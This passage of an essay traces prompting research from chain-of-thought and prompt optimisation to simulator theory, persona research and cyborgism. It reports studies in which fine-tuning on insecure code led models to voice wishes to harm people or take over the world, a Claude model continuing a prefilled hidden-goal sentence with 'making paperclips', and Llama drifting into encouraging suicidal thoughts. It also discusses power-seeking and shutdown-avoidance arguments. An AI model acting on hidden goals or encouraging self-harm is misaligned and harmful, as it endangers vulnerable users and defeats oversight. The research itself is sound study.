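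Reasoning in steps also doesn't help with every task. In the same experiments, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which collected results from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. They also found that the steps mainly help a model carry out calculations correctly. This supports the argument about scratch space, because the tasks that improved most are those in which one intermediate result depends on another.

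### Models that reason without a prompt

Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into their models. Sprague and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already reasoned this way by default on suitable problems, so a phrase asking for steps adds less. When Pushkin and colleagues added such a phrase on GSM8K, Mathstral's score rose from 83.8% to 86.1% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 88.6% to 90.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, which sometimes answers before it reasons, gained far more, rising from 67.3% to 81.4%.

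Worked examples have done worse. With up to 16 human-written solutions in the prompt, Mathstral never scored above 74.2%, almost ten points below its score with the question alone. Most of the loss disappeared when the examples were Mathstral's own solutions. Pushkin and colleagues conclude that imitating someone else's style and format distracts the model from the problem.

Current reasoning models write a long stretch of reasoning before they reply. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites research in which asking such models for a chain of thought lowered their scores on tasks from cognitive psychology. But a prompt can still usefully influence how long they reason. In the guide's example, ChatGPT-5 miscounted the references in a list after reasoning for less than five seconds, and counted them correctly in a new conversation after about 400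 seconds.

However, more reasoning is not always the best use of computation. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that models that skip the long preliminary reasoning can match or beat those that use it, if they get many attempts and only one has to be correct.

### Prompts that models revise

Automatic prompt optimisation is a closer descendant of metaprompts. Gwern had used "meta-prompt" more narrowly, for a prompt with an explicit instruction to write prompts, and optimisers use the word in much the same way. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version. A model answers a set of training questions with the current prompt. A program then puts the prompt and the wrongly answered questions into a meta-prompt, with instructions for a model to analyse the failures and write better versions. The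 program tests these on separate questions, keeps the best and repeats the cycle up to three times. With the metaprompts of 2021, GPT-3 wrote a procedure for one question and followed it without any test of whether it was good.

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) give the revising model more to learn from by showing it the full record of each attempt, including the reasoning and any comments from the scoring program, such as error messages from code that would not run. Their method also keeps every prompt that does best on at least one test problem, unless another prompt does at least as well on every problem, and picks the next prompt to revise from those it has kept. This prevents the search from settling too early on a single approach.

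GEPA's total gain across the benchmarks was 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, the leading earlier optimiser. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA also beat a form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, by 6% on average over six tasks. It did so with as little as one thirty-fifth of the trial runs.

One of their examples comes from a system that answers questions by searching a document collection twice. The original prompt for the second search only listed the inputs and asked for a query, which makes it close to a pure signifier. GEPA's version fills most of a page. It explains that the first search has already used the original question, warns against paraphrasing that question, and advises searching for the wider region if the first document covers only a small parish. The new prompt does more than identify a familiar task, because some of it describes how this particular system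 works, which the model could not have known from training.

Such gains are uneven. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 141 optimisation runs on chess puzzles with eight models. Optimisation worked for only some combinations of model and method, and it made all but one of the models more expensive to run. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) adds that a prompt optimised for one benchmark often loses its advantage on another benchmark or with a different model. According to research cited in *p1* (2026), the advantage sometimes carries over between related models.

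## From prompt programming to simulator theory and cyborgism

Prompt optimisers such as GEPA use a program to choose among prompts. Reynolds and McDonell also wanted people to choose among the continuations of a single prompt. They wrote about this idea in *Multiversal views on language models*, published in February 2021, the same month as *Prompt Programming*. The paper treats GPT-3 as a generator of many possible texts and describes a writing tool for exploring them.

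### A tree of continuations

Unless the temperature is close to zero, running the same prompt twice usually gives two different texts. Each text can branch again at its next token, so the possible continuations form a tree with the prompt as its root, and an ordinary chat window shows one path through it. A writer who asks for five continuations at each of ten points has 5¹⁰ paths to choose from, or almost ten million.

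The present scene is uncertain, as well as the future, because a prompt never describes its scene completely. Suppose a story opens with a woman alone at a station with a suitcase. She could be running away or coming home, and a later sentence can settle which was true all along. Reynolds and McDonell think people imagine scenes in a similar way when they read and write fiction.

Reynolds and McDonell present what they learned from building and testing the tool as early insights. The paper doesn't name the tool, but tools of this kind became known as looms, after janus's program Loom. The user chooses how many continuations the model should write and how long they should be, then reads them and carries on from any of them. According to *preface to simulacra and simulators*, the multiverse idea helped inspire Loom. The LessWrong post *link to language models are multiverse generators* credits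 the blog of janus, "author of Simulators", with introducing the idea. The essay it links to was published on the website generative.ink, which also has a guide to prompts that refers to *Prompt Programming* as "my paper".

### Simulators and simulacra

janus's essay of September 2022 keeps much of the earlier thinking about prompts. janus repeats the complaint that few-shot benchmarks understate GPT-3, and still advises people to prompt for a process that would find the truth. One could ask a model for an article from 2,000 years in the future that contains the solution to AI alignment. But an article presents a finished solution, and the order in which it does so is probably a poor order for working the solution out.

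The main addition is a distinction between the model and what appears in its text. The model is a simulator, a rule that continues any text it receives. The characters and processes in the text are simulacra. janus compares the rule to the laws of physics. Every student who sits an exam obeys those laws, but when one of them fails, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course. In the same way, a wrong answer from GPT-3 shows that one simulacrum, called up by one prompt, got the question wrong. (janus grants that the comparison is imperfect, because some of the knowledge is in the model itself.)

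Reynolds and McDonell used imaginary writers to help write prompts. janus uses simulacra to clarify confused questions, such as whether GPT-3 is an agent with goals. A character in a story can plan and pursue a goal, but the model can just as readily continue the story with an accident that ruins the plan.

janus derives this from the way base models learn. For each token, training penalises the model by

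loss = −log q(the token that actually came next)

where q is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose that after a certain passage, 60% of texts continue with A and 40% with B. A system that earns a point for each correct guess should always guess A. The average loss here is −0.6 log q(A) − 0.4 log q(B), which is lowest when q(A) is exactly 0.6. Training therefore favours a model that reproduces the whole range of what people write, including their mistakes. It doesn't specifically favour true answers.

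This leads janus to the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the model's own limit. The name refers to the orthogonality thesis, an older idea in alignment research that an agent of any intelligence can have almost any goal.

### What changes for alignment

Alignment theory had concentrated on systems that pursue a goal. By one standard argument, almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain power and avoid being shut down. janus sees no reason to expect GPT-3 to steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, as an agent that wanted to predict text correctly might. In training, the model only predicts text that already exists, and nothing rewards it for the consequences of what it writes.

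The danger then lies mostly with the simulacra, since a model with no ambitions can still simulate an ambitious and capable character. That makes prompting an alignment problem, because someone has to decide which characters to call up and how to specify them. The argument depends on training producing a model that only predicts. janus left open whether it does, and what happens when developers train the model further with rewards.

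### Does "simulator" say anything new?

Critics on LessWrong objected that the theory is either false, if it is meant to describe what happens inside the network, or nearly empty. One critic gave the example of a web page that prints a hash, a short code computed from a text and practically impossible to reverse, followed by the text itself. The writer had the text all along, but a model that reads from left to right would have to reverse the hash to predict the text, so it can't succeed by imitating what the writer did.

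Defenders replied that the theory is about the growing text. In their account, the text is the state of the simulated world and the model supplies the rule for moving from one state to the next, however it computes each token. The critic answered that almost any system that runs in steps would then be a simulator, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Another reader had made the same complaint about the term "multiverse generator", since a chess engine such as Stockfish also produces a branching tree of weighted options.

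The best reply uses a chess example. Given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, AlphaZero will not continue as Carlsen would, because it was trained to win. By that test, a network trained to predict human players' moves is a simulator, unlike an engine trained to win. This gives the word "simulator" a meaning, but that meaning depends on the training objective. One defender conceded that the theory is no more accurate than thinking directly about next-token prediction, but valued it as a shorthand that makes larger thoughts easier.

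Using the shorthand to predict a base model means asking who would have written the text so far, as the earlier advice suggested. The answer is only a first guess, since no human writer knows as much as a large model. Models have since outperformed people on many tasks, although some readers had concluded that a simulator of human text never could. janus had rejected that conclusion in the essay, arguing that a model can learn more from a body of text than the most capable of the text's writers knew.

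### One trained character

These defences concern base models. Most people now use post-trained models, which answer as the same helpful assistant in almost every conversation. One can therefore reasonably object that such a model has become one trained character and no longer simulates many writers.

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accept most of that description and fit it into a version of simulator theory. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, credit the general idea to janus and several others. In their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example, with a request x and a response y, is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. One can write this like the earlier formula for examples in a prompt, although post-training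 changes the model's weights:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

Their best evidence is a surprising result from Betley and colleagues (2025). Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Someone who slips security holes into code unasked is more likely to be malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that a malicious character starts with a probability of 5% and is 20 times as likely as a well-meaning one to write such code. A single example then raises its probability to 51%. If the request explicitly asks for insecure code, both characters are about equally likely to write it, and the probability stays near 5%. In experiments, adding explicit requests for insecure code to the training data did prevent the broader misbehaviour.

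Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that post-training had no apparent reason to encourage. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a half-sentence about not revealing its secret goal. Even after post-training, the model continued this opening as existing texts would suggest, with "making paperclips", the stock goal of a dangerous AI in discussions of AI takeover.

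Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, generated 1,200 responses per role and averaged the network's internal activity over the responses that fitted the role. The main difference among the roles was similar in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to roles like reviewer and consultant, and the model's default character lay almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues then defined an "Assistant Axis":

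axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity across the other roles

Pushing the activity away from the Assistant along this axis made the models more likely to identify as someone else. Stronger pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

Conversation alone can also move a model along the axis. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to the Assistant, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own nature drew them away. In one test with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far its activity could move along the axis reduced the problem. Lu and colleagues also passed Gemma's responses through its base version and found almost the same main differences between characters, which suggests that these differences arose before post-training. They conclude that post-training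 "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant.

The objection is right about a model's usual behaviour, but the other characters are still there. It is less clear whether the network has purposes of its own. Marks and colleagues contrast a picture of the network as an actor that plays the Assistant for hidden purposes with one of it as an engine that runs the character and has no purposes. They are unsure how completely their persona selection model explains an assistant's behaviour. They also ask what will happen as developers use more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* thought this question especially important, citing a scenario in which such training comes to use more computing power than the original training on text. Reinforcement learning is also the hardest case for janus's theory,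 which argues that a predictor has no ambitions because its training ignores consequences.

### Cyborgism

In February 2023, Nicholas Kees and janus turned the theory into a research strategy in *Cyborgism*. They propose to speed up alignment research by having people work very closely with base models. Their main criticism is of OpenAI's plan to hand more and more alignment research to AI systems while humans supervised.

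Base models made poor research assistants. They drifted from their goal, failed to keep track of long documents, had little information about their actual situation and gave erratic results. Developers treated these traits as faults to repair, but Kees and janus argue that repairing them would supply what a model lacks to be a dangerous autonomous agent. In their view, an automated researcher good enough to transform the field would already be close to posing a threat itself, which would leave little time to benefit from it. They also object that post-training narrows the range of ideas a person can get from a model.

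Their alternative is to leave the model as a simulator and have a person supply the goals. Erratic output then becomes useful. If only 5% of a model's suggestions are good, a product that shows one suggestion is nearly worthless, but a researcher who reads 20 and can recognise a good one has a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

An appendix by janus describes the practice. janus generates several continuations, picks one, and usually branches again within a paragraph. The number of continuations varies from a handful to more than 100, depending on how soon a good one appears. janus writes little by hand, often only half a sentence or a single word, and steers mostly by selection. This can work because choosing one of eight continuations ten times in a row selects one of 8¹⁰ (about a billion) possible paths, while the person reads only 80 passages.

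janus started in 2020 with AI Dungeon, where each new attempt took about 15 seconds, and then built a web app that showed up to a dozen continuations at once. The stories improved so much that janus almost believed the company had changed the model. In one story, a character described a "Loom of Time", and janus steered another branch until it produced an operating manual for the device. After getting direct access to GPT-3, janus built Loom. janus's largest tree had about 10,000 pages, with a longest path of about 300.

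janus used GPT-3 to explore ideas about alignment, simulate critics and generate comment threads on drafts. Even so, janus writes that it had not been a massive direct help with alignment research, because the model was too weak. The benefit was mostly a better understanding of language models, including an early grasp of why reasoning in steps works. This is one enthusiast's testimony, and Kees and janus acknowledge that much of the evidence for their approach is anecdotal.

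They discuss other risks at length. Making a tool more useful tends to make it more like an agent, much as a missile becomes more accurate once it can steer itself. A record of a person's choices is also ideal data for training a system to make them without the person. They worry most that people building more powerful AI could use the same tools. They suggest avoiding public demonstrations, restricting access and, if necessary, abandoning the project.

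### Who is steering?

Kees and janus define a cyborg as a combination of human and model in which the human is "the only one steering". Several commenters doubted this. One, who liked the proposal, called the claim false unless qualified, because steering also happens in the text the model writes between human choices. A simulated character can pursue a goal there, and the model's output already carries values from its training data. Another thought the most basic objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether the person is still in control. A supporter of the proposal agreed that it needed an answer to this.

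janus's own account gives the challenge some support. The manual for the Loom of Time came from janus's selections, but janus neither chose nor expected the premise under which it appeared, or even that it would be a manual. Selection can reject whatever a person dislikes, but only from what the model offers. The offers can also change what the person wants, and janus says that the purpose of a text almost always shifted along the way.

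One user wrote that the barrier between generated text and their own thoughts had disappeared, so hurtful lines from invented characters affected them. janus had experienced the same merging and had designed interfaces to encourage it. janus replied that seeing many continuations side by side helped because it showed how arbitrary each one was, but still advised that only psychologically resilient people should take up the practice.

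### Looms in an age of research agents

Developers have since built several more looms. Conjecture, the alignment company where janus wrote the simulator essay, had its own version called Bonsai. The Loom plugin for Obsidian, a popular note-taking program, adds the tree to notes and works with models from several companies. Users can generate a set of alternatives from any point in a note with a keystroke. OpenLoom, a proposed common standard for such tools, applies the same tree structure to chats, so a user can return to any message and follow a different reply.

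janus worked almost entirely with base models, because the method depends on continuations that differ widely. Someone who branches a chat with a post-trained assistant has a narrower choice, mostly among replies from one character.

Meanwhile, AI laboratories have taken the course that Kees and janus opposed, and now use autonomous agents for research. A commenter had predicted in 2023 that agents would win on speed, citing Amdahl's law. If a model takes over a share p of the work and does it instantly, the work as a whole speeds up by at most

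S = 1 / (1 − p)

Delegating half the work can at most double its speed, while delegating 90% can increase it up to tenfold. A person who reads and chooses at every paragraph keeps a large share of the work, while an agent can take over nearly all of it. A defender replied that nobody yet knew how much research steered by people could gain from better tools. Another commenter observed that the same limit would slow down a human-model pair whose goals had gone wrong.

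Part of the case for cyborgism was the claim that language models are badly suited to working as research agents, and the success of such agents has made that claim outdated. Their success is not evidence against the warning that fixing the models' weaknesses as agents would produce systems with goals of their own, because that warning assumed the fixes would work.
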